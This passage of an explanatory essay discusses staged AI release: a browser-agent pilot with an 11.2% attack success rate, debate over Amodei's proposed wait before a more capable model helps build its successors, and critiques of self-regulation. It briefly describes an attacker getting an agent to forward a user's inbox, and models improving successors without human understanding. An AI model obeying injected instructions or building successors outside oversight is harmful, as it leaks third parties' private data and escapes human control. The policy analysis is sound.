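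Simon Willison, an AI researcher, considered an 11.2% success rate for attacks unacceptable, particularly with several companies releasing browser agents. Anthropic had measured this rate before the pilot, so it had to justify accepting it by the pilot's restrictions and by how much else there was to learn, rather than by the need for real-world evidence.

The pilot's users had volunteered, but other people could also be harmed. If an attacker gets an agent to forward a user's inbox, everyone who has written to that user loses some privacy, and nobody can make a leaked medical letter private again. The refund agent's customers didn't volunteer for a trial either, but the shop can at least tell them that they are dealing with an agent, offer them a person instead, and compensate them for its mistakes.

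Some failures are too serious to learn from, because even one would be a catastrophe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the main goal should be to prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. A small release can't provide that confidence, because a system could behave well throughout the trial and then fail in a situation the trial didn't include.

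People also disagree about who should decide when to expand a release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes as a source of danger. A company in that position gains customers by expanding a release early, while outsiders bear part of the risk.

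The case for learning through release is strongest when failures are small, someone notices them quickly and the company can fix them. The refund agent's limited stage meets these conditions, but a pilot of an agent with access to private messages doesn't, even with only 1,000 users.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation. One proposal is in effect a staged release that starts inside the company. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer.

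Amodei wants to stop AI models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A wait would also give people time to find a model's defects before the model passes them on. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models is a mild example of such a defect. OpenAI removed the cause about four months after launching GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. A ninety-day wait might not have been long enough, although OpenAI would presumably have moved faster if the habit had been dangerous.

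The proposal sets a period of time rather than an amount of use. The developer would learn little in sixty days if the model did hardly any real work. If it did 10,000 varied tasks a day and people found no serious failures, the developer could conclude that the rate of serious failures was below about 1 in 200,000 tasks. Both the proposal and the EU's rule on new trading algorithms would be stronger if they specified the evidence needed to move on.

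Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. The table gives the AI Futures Project's very uncertain median estimates of how much it would delay two milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

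The estimates for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates this puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

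Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

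*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the whole plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't. This objection applies more strongly to compulsory audits, which have fixed costs, than to the waiting period, which would apply only to the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify.

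A waiting period would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when its researchers start using it. Amodei's outline would require companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Those evaluators could check whether a new model was already helping to build the next one.
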